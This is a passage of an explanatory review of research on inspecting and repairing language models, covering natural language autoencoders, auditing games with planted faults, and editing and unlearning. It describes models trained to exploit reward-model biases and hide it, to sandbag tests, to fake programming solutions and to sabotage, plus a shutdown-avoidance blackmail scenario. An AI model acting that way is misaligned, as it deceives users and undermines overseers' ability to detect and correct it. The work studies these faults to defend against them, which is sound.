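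Denamganaï proves a more general result. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "punished" when it should write "rewarded", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. Call the swap π. The reconstruction is then:

AR(π⁻¹(π(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

The rebuilt activation is the same as before, so the loss and the FVE don't change. But anyone who read the descriptions would get every statement about rewards backwards. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule out this kind of error.

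The proof shows what could happen, not how often it does. An NLA starts with ordinary English summaries, and the penalty for drifting away from them discourages private meanings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the text's meaning. Denamganaï gave descriptions from two released NLAs to a reconstructor that had not trained with them, and found signs of a private convention in the NLA for Gemma 3 but not in the one for Qwen2.5. In Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace listings developed private codes in all five standard runs.

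Even without a code, scoring descriptions by reconstruction may do little to keep their details accurate. Dingeto took 1,517 specific statements from descriptions by the Qwen2.5 NLA and changed each to a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the method also failed to detect most cases of a topic that he knew the activation contained. But paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the reconstruction, while hiding their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

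Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a somewhat more encouraging result with their own NLA, where deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false statements close to the topic also mattered more than unrelated ones, so the reconstructor may be responding to relevance rather than truth. The experiment tested only statements about the text, so it provides no evidence about statements on the model's reasoning.

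### Do the descriptions help anyone predict what a model will do?

A description might contain errors and still be useful. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

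They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus did no better when it could consult an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than when it saw only the transcript. Two other companies' models gave the same result. The tools sometimes revealed something useful and sometimes misled Opus. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they described the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

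Denamganaï asked for less. A judge had to pick a true account of a conversation from a set of fluent alternatives, each with one or two false details. He measured how far each kind of evidence took the judge from the score it got with shuffled evidence towards a perfect one:

gain = (score − shuffled score) ÷ (1 − shuffled score)

The gain was 92 to 100% with the transcript. With NLA descriptions, it was 12% for Qwen2.5 and about 25% for Gemma 3. An activation oracle gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The NLA descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

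A harder test of the NLA was whether its descriptions would reveal something the transcript doesn't show, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Running the model again without the hint settles the question. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in this case, the descriptions left out information that the activations contained.

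The most favourable evidence comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3, with 8 billion weights, to guess an essay writer's native language, the period of a book, and the age of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and did much better than Qwen3 did with either source, which limits the method's practical value for small models, though a developer studying its strongest model has no stronger one to use instead.

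Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Its descriptions improved on every test during the first 100 steps. After that, they became worse at indicating a book's period and naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer replaces useful information with details that improve reconstruction more.

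### Making the descriptions more accurate

An NLA that reads one layer can miss what the model represents at another, but reading more layers partly remedies this. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA for Qwen3 was better at revealing certain secret words when given activations from earlier layers, even though it was trained on layer 24. They then built a version that reads 28 layers at once, along with a summary of activations from earlier tokens. It matched or beat the original on most of their tests.

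The researchers also tried rewarding true statements directly. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and gave higher scores to statements that were specific and correct. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions became vague. For example, a description of a notice about a university's Korean programme turned into one about an "academic event or presentation announcement". When they added the reward only for the last 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

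The reward covers only statements that Opus could check. Opus was instructed to ignore statements about the model's inner state, the ones a developer most wants to trust.

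## How well do inspection tools find faults that researchers have planted?

To test an inspection tool on a fault whose cause they know, researchers plant the fault by training a model to have it. They call this model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In a test called an auditing game, they give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and the investigators win if they identify it. If investigators win more often with the tool than without it, the tool is useful, at least for faults of that kind.

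### A model that exploited its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first large auditing game at Anthropic in March 2025. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that they wanted "to be ahead of the curve" and study hidden objectives before these became a real danger.

The fault involved the reward model, the separate model that scores answers during RL. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly, even when this was bad for the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training:

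1. The model read invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. SFT and RL taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

According to a United Nations University commentary, the model kept pursuing high scores even after it was trained not to admit doing so. An investigator could easily notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but had to find the reason for it to win the game.

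*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that one way they found it was by inspecting which SAE features were active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the documents about the invented study. Developers have their own training data, but it may be less helpful. The data behind ChatGPT's goblins and Claude's unwanted Russian contained examples of the behaviour but no documents explaining it.

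Human games also produce little data, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team look for models that deliberately did badly on tests. With only ten models and one team, they couldn't estimate how often each method would succeed. SAEs and probes looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were doing badly on purpose. They accept that these later results are not strong evidence that the tools would have won the game.

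### The same game with automated investigators

AI agents can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It won the Marks game 13% of the time and often fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. If somebody could always recognise the right answer, four independent attempts would do about as well (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%), so the agents were probably repeating one another's mistakes or overlooking good findings.

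Those agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the documents about the invented study. The agents may therefore have been using the SAE as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA. They trained both tools only on general text. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The results depended on which training data the agent could search:

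- **No training data.** Agents with an NLA could find the root cause, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".
- **All the training data.** The NLA raised the success rate here too.
- **Only the pretraining text.** Plain search did very well and the NLA added nothing. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

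Agents did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data. When they also had the SFT and RL data, they assumed the fault came from that data and mostly searched the wrong place.

The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped agents explain the habits they had seen, but did not help them find many more.

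The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. A developer would build an NLA in the same way, which makes the test realistic. But when a description mentioned the study, that information could have come from the NLA's own weights as well as from the activation. The researchers had also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The change seems fair, although it would have helped NLA users more than agents that relied on search.

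### Fourteen behaviours, planted four ways

A tool that works on one fault may fail on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of models planted with 14 different hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and a third fakes solutions to programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code.

The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to deny it, using either examples of good denials alone or examples of both denials and confessions. The second method worked better.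 Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could converse with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The comparison covers about 11,600 investigations, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

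Conversation alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box:

- **Text completion (58.0%)** removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- **User sampling (53.2%)** has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling (51.6%)** makes the model's reply begin with words that the investigator has chosen.

These figures are for versions in which a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. When Haiku wrote its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than conversation.

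User sampling was especially good at exposing a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led Haiku to compare how the model treated people from different companies. Haiku found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped find it.

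White-box tools helped with some models. On those trained on documents and on denials alone, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they changed it by less than a percentage point. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered Haiku's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, an SAE raised the number of successful runs out of 16 from 1 to 8 and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

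### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the investigating agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason for it is that agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, Haiku never used it.

Agents also follow false leads. One tool steered the model towards honesty, but the steered model often reported faults it didn't have. Haiku investigated these instead of the real fault, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

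Even accurate evidence may not lead an investigator to the right explanation. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. Haiku then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check whether the model was writing the test answers into its solutions. The researchers expect more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

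Finding a fault is easier when the model doesn't hide it. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's auditing process on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of the two harmless models.

### When a model won't explain itself

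Black-box tools may do well in auditing games because the models reveal too much. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by setting in advance how honestly each model would explain itself.

Researchers trained 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten. A third of the copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false one, and a third learned only to answer yes or no.

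An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. The advantage that a tool can provide has a mathematical limit:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

- *Y* is the model's decision on a new case, *X*.
- *D* is the set of ten decisions that the agent has seen.
- *V* is the model's own explanation.
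- *W* is the output of the tool.
- *I* is how much information *W* adds about *Y* for somebody who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

If the explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, even a perfect investigator gains at most √(0.005/2), or 5 percentage points. A fair test must therefore compare the tool with the best an investigator can do by asking the model.

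| What the agent had | Accuracy with no explanation | With true explanations | With false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
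| Also the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, the best tools were gradients and a refinement of them called relevance patching. Both estimate how much each piece of information affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching helped most when the agent had little other information. With only three decisions to learn from, it raised accuracy by about 10 points, except when the models' explanations were truthful.

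The other tools mostly described the prompt instead of the decision. Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each tool gave to five of the ten pieces of information. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the model's rule used that piece. For the logit lens, only 2% depended on this, while 47% depended on which piece it was. For example, the logit lens may have shown that a model was reading about a car's colour, but not whether the colour mattered to its decision.

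A program that used no internal information came fairly close to relevance patching. It searched through possible rules of the right form, took a vote among those that fit the ten decisions, and scored 77.1% with no explanations and 78.5% with false ones. But it knew in advance what kind of rule to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't.

Zhong and colleagues also had a Claude agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tried 78 versions and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

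### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar test to natural behaviour, and found no benefit from NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs. They built the test as follows:

1. The model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers.
2. An Opus agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. It collects 30 new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
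3. The researchers turn some of the edits into claims that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the cases in between.
4. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and a claim, uses a tool up to five times, and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

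The correct answers come from the measurements, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion about what caused the behaviour. The researchers had 1,294 claims for Gemma 3. Letting the predictor use the tools more often, or on more tokens, made no real difference. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's instructions and settings, but this brought no gain.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better on planted faults than on natural behaviour because planted faults often produce activations that the prompt doesn't explain. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviour often has a cause that is already in the prompt, such as a misleading name in a piece of code, so the active concepts don't look unusual.

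The researchers also question how much NLAs add as a source of hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the original NLA paper to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations of each. The models saw no transcripts or activations, and their training had ended before the paper came out. In at least 60% of attempts on each behaviour, the NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses. For the replies in the wrong language, Claude Opus 4.1's first guess was faulty training data in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5's was in 3 of 10.

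This weakens the case for NLAs as a source of new ideas, though the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. An NLA can still help a developer choose between several plausible guesses, as it did in the Russian example.

Here is how the main comparisons fit together:

| Study | Fault or behaviour | Tools | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Exploiting reward models | Chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | One agent working alone, 13% | 42% when many agents combined their findings |
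| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The same | NLA, SAE, data search | Agents without the NLA or SAE | NLA helped unless agents had only the pretraining text; SAE didn't reliably help |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | 12 black-box and white-box tools | Conversation, 35.5% | 58.0% with the best black-box tool; white-box tools helped on some models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Hidden decision rules, no explanations | Gradients, SAEs, circuits and others | Ten decisions, 75.0% | 79.7% with relevance patching; little or no gain from SAEs or circuits |
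| Karvonen and colleagues | Natural behaviour | NLA, activation oracle, SAE | Transcript | No gain |

### One quirk, seven ways to train it

The main objection to auditing games is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or different from them. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short round of training on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves a trace in the model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be harder to separate from everything else the model learns.

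Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting each of three harmless quirks in different ways in models with about 1 billion weights. The quirks were a belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

They made six versions of each quirk by training on example conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. For a more realistic seventh version, they edited the quirk into the preference data that Ai2 had used for Olmo 2 and repeated that whole stage of training. They adjusted the training so that most versions showed the quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one version just because its quirk was stronger.

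The tools' success still varied widely. The more realistic version was usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering to expose. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so the variation was probably not due to chance. Adding unrelated data, which researchers had recommended to make model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

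Szablewski and colleagues then used the models' answers to train a second set of models, a process called distillation. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose originals had learned the quirk from preference pairs. The researchers suggest that unnatural training text leaves a recognisable trace, which distilled models lack because they learn from another model's ordinary answers.

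Most of the strongest results also required a copy of the model without the quirk for comparison. A developer investigating a fault that nobody planted may not have such a copy.

AuditBench also shows, on a larger model, that auditing results can depend heavily on which group of models is tested. Across all the tools, Haiku found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

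### Planting a fault can damage the model

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that training a model to have a fault can also damage its other abilities, which can make some inspection tools look worse. Planted faults are therefore not always easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

They retested 80 of the Pando models, which had learned to answer only yes or no. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and another model could often tell their written reasoning from the original Gemma model's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules using preference pairs, the models kept more of their abilities. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens tended to reveal the quirk better in those that scored higher on a general knowledge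 test (rank correlation 0.76).

A simple way to repair some of the damage is to mix the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

The model keeps all of its new training at *q* = 1 and returns to the original at *q* = 0. Wang and colleagues varied *q* in a model they had trained to recommend aggressive treatment more often for young patients. At *q* = 0.8, the bias appeared about as often as before, while the model recovered some of its medical accuracy and its reasoning became more natural. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to be useful for testing.

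The researchers then had an agent audit 163 medical models with biases about race, gender or age. White-box tools helped the agent find race bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding age bias. Realism had no consistent effect. The Jacobian lens revealed more about race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to correct for realism by assuming that every result on a planted fault is too optimistic.

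### The case for planted faults

Zhong and colleagues defend their method by arguing that failure on an easy problem is informative, because a tool that can't recover a simple rule from ten labelled pieces of information probably won't find a subtle objective in a much larger model. This is persuasive when the planted fault is easier in every way that affects the tool's performance. The retest by Wang and colleagues weakens the argument for the logit lens, which may have done badly partly because training had damaged the models.

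Success on a planted fault is harder to generalise from. When an NLA reveals that a model is exploiting its grader, this shows that the tool can find at least one hidden objective, but not how often it would find one that came from ordinary training and that no document had described.

Tests on natural behaviour can't fully replace tests with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't need a tool to predict the effect of editing a prompt, because they can edit it and see. Developers most need these tools for questions they can't check in any other way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's answer. Tests with known answers are the only way to measure how far to trust the tools on such questions, so the researchers consider it a bad sign when a tool fails one.

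The practical response is to test each tool on more kinds of model organism. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting every fault in several ways and reporting how often each model shows it. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking what else the training changed. Researchers could add distilled models with relatively little compute. In the tests with activation oracles, models distilled from preference-tuned models were at least as hard to investigate as those with the quirk built into Olmo's own training data, and they didn't require repeating that training.

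## Can a fault be corrected inside a trained model?

A repair succeeds if it permanently removes the fault and breaks nothing else. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) sets out a strict test of whether a correction produces the right behaviour or just a different mistake, whether it spares decisions that were already right, and whether there are enough cases to be sure. The paper's experiments don't examine whether a correction lasts. Researchers who study unlearning test this by training the corrected model further to see if the fault returns.

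Developers have six main kinds of repair, listed here from lightest to heaviest:

| Repair | What the developer changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The text that the model reads | Extra tokens in every conversation |
| Steering | The activations, while the model runs | Finding a direction, then a little computation on every use |
| Weight editing | A few chosen weights | A short calculation for each fact |
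| Unlearning | Many weights | A short training run, with examples of what to forget and what to keep |
| Further fine-tuning | Many or all of the weights | New examples and a training run |
| Retraining on corrected data | All the weights, from the stage where the fault entered | Up to the full price of the model |

### Instructions and steering

An instruction to the model takes effect at once, and a developer can withdraw it just as quickly. OpenAI used one to stop Codex from mentioning goblins. But the fault remains in the weights, so it can reappear wherever the instruction is missing.

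Steering also leaves the weights unchanged. Li and Li tried it on how AI agents decide, before acting, whether to call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. They trained a linear probe to recognise from the activations when a model was about to make a particular kind of mistake. When the probe flagged that mistake, they added a steering direction meant to correct it.

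In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions on a test of 548. A random direction of the same size gained only 14, so the choice of direction mattered. But the total hides a lot of damage:

- The probe flagged 200 wrong decisions. Of these, 107 became right, 46 became wrong in a different way, and 47 stayed the same.
- It also flagged 93 decisions that were already right, and 52 of them became wrong.

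Li and Li illustrate this with requests about flights. When a user forgets to name a departure city, the steered model correctly asks for it. When a user wants a flight's status, which the available tool can't provide, the model asks for a flight number instead of declining. When a user has given every detail, the model asks a question instead of searching. Making the probe stricter didn't solve the problem, because more than half of the correct decisions it flagged still became wrong.

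The best result came from Qwen3-8B, where steering corrected 38 of 87 mistakes, turned 14 into different mistakes and made no correct decision wrong. This result passed the test, but the probe had flagged only six correct decisions, too few to show that steering is safe for them. Two other models had promising results but too few cases to pass. In Mistral-7B, steering along the chosen direction did worse than steering along random ones.

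It can also be hard to pick the right direction. Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The features had similar labels, but only one led to blackmail when strengthened. Suppressing one of the others would probably have had no effect.

### Rewriting one fact

Weight editing makes a permanent change, so nothing extra has to run when people use the model. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact:

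1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded the activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation to its original value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

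This procedure is called causal tracing. It pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME treats one of these feed-forward parts as a store of keys and values. A table of weights, *W*, turns the neurons' activations, *k*, into the part's output, *v* = *Wk*. The key *k* identifies the subject, and the value *v* contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers need two lists of numbers:

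- *k*₁ is the key for the Space Needle, averaged over 50 short texts that end with its name.
- *v*₁ is a new value that makes the model answer "Paris". A search finds it, while trying to keep the model's idea of what the Space Needle is unchanged.

They then replace *W* with:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

The difference *v*₁ − *Wk*₁ is the required correction to the output. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and *C*⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that are common in the keys of other subjects. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

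Suppose keys and values have only two numbers and *C* can be ignored. The value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), and the edit moves it to Paris by adding (−1, 1) times the key's first number to every value. The Space Needle's value becomes (0, 1), and a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected. But another Seattle landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) goes from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Paris. An edit can therefore also change the values of subjects with similar keys.

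Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of invented facts. The new answer became more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. However, ROME changes a fact in one direction only. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about which landmark is in Seattle, which requires a second edit.

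### The facts that should change too

A real change in the world usually affects several facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give the example of telling a model that the musician Prince has a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. A model that had absorbed this would answer related questions as follows:

| Question | Answer after the edit |
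|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas, because Prince founded it |
| Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Nicholas, because this is Prince's full name |
| Who is Prince's other sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
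| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The researchers tested ROME and two other editing methods on questions like these. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, even though the researchers counted only successful edits and questions that the model could already answer. With GPT-2, ROME scored 27% on logical consequences, like the one in the first row, and 38% on both two-step questions and facts that should have stayed the same. All the methods did well when the question used another name for the same person.

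Stating a single new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the editing methods. With a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights, this simpler method scored 29 points higher than ROME. But a developer can't put thousands of corrections into every prompt.

Newer editing methods still often fail to carry a change through to its logical consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, after edits to facts about well-known subjects, three methods scored between 19% and 26% on questions about those consequences. All three scored zero on one kind of two-step question.

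Edits may generalize poorly because they link two names instead of creating a new belief. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English instead of French. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also gave "English" when the sentence ended in "is not". When they edited the model with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English, it still tended to answer "English". All nine methods they tested failed on negated questions.

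### Realistic tests and many edits

Early tests made editing look better than it was. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of a Llama 2 model's wrong answers, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

The old tests gave the model the correct earlier tokens each time it generated a new one, so a mistake couldn't affect the rest of the answer. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the expected answer was "April 1st". The old tests would have kept only the first two words and marked the answer correct.

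A developer also has to correct more than one fact. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate was about 10%, and ROME's was 0.1%. New edits overwrote earlier ones, and the model became harder to edit. One method, GRACE, didn't change unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

More recent methods do less damage to a model over long sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older methods sharply reduce a model's general abilities after 5,000 edits, while its method keeps most of them near their original level after 10,000. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its original average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The method changes only entries in a separate lookup memory, so it works only on models that have one.

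These results concern general abilities, which are easier to preserve than particular facts. *EtCon* (2025) roughly doubled or tripled the best previous overall scores on several realistic tests of repeated editing, but it scored only 24% to 34% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

### Finding a fact doesn't show where to change it

ROME's inventors chose which layers to edit partly because causal tracing had pointed to them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing is a good guide to which layers to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, then tried editing each fact at different layers.

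The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked. The researchers then designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped predict success on that task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layers would still have worked better than using tracing to choose them.

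This makes sense because every layer adds to the same running vector, so a large enough addition at one layer can probably outweigh a fact that the model retrieves at another. But it weakens a common argument for inspection tools, that finding the part responsible for a fault shows where to repair it. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the researchers had found where the model stored the fact.

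### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The sure way to do this is to retrain without the data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) considers such exact methods infeasible for large language models. Developers therefore use approximations:

- **Gradient ascent** trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse, usually alongside ordinary training on text it should still predict well.
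- **RMU** pushes the activations on an unwanted subject towards a random direction, while keeping other activations close to what they were.
- **Neuron editing** can remove private details. Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, describes translating a neuron's output into scores for words, lowering the scores of the sensitive ones, and converting the result back into weights.

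A developer could also go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned the unwanted material, but this would discard everything useful it has learned since. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that a developer can do better by restoring the model's earlier predictions on the unwanted subject alone. This brought the model's results about twice as close to those of a model retrained without the data as methods that simply suppressed the subject did.

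Unlearned knowledge often comes back easily. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of a model with 1 billion weights and then applied the unlearning method RMU. They fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the data. This took only 150,000 tokens, which would cost less than a cent at Denain and Wu's prices. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but still very little compared with pretraining.

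*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the fragility of unlearning to methods that mainly change the strongest directions in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. It reports that unlearning lasts longer with a method that targets weaker directions.

A model trained to forget facts often still contains them. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about fictional authors. They used the Jacobian lens to look for a forgotten name in a model's activations when the model didn't output it. A score of 1 means that the name was as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means that it was no more accessible than in a model that had never been trained on the facts. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0.

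Models with higher scores recovered the facts in fewer training steps (rank correlation −0.70). The scores didn't predict which facts would return, so they are useful for comparing models but not for confirming that a particular fact is gone.

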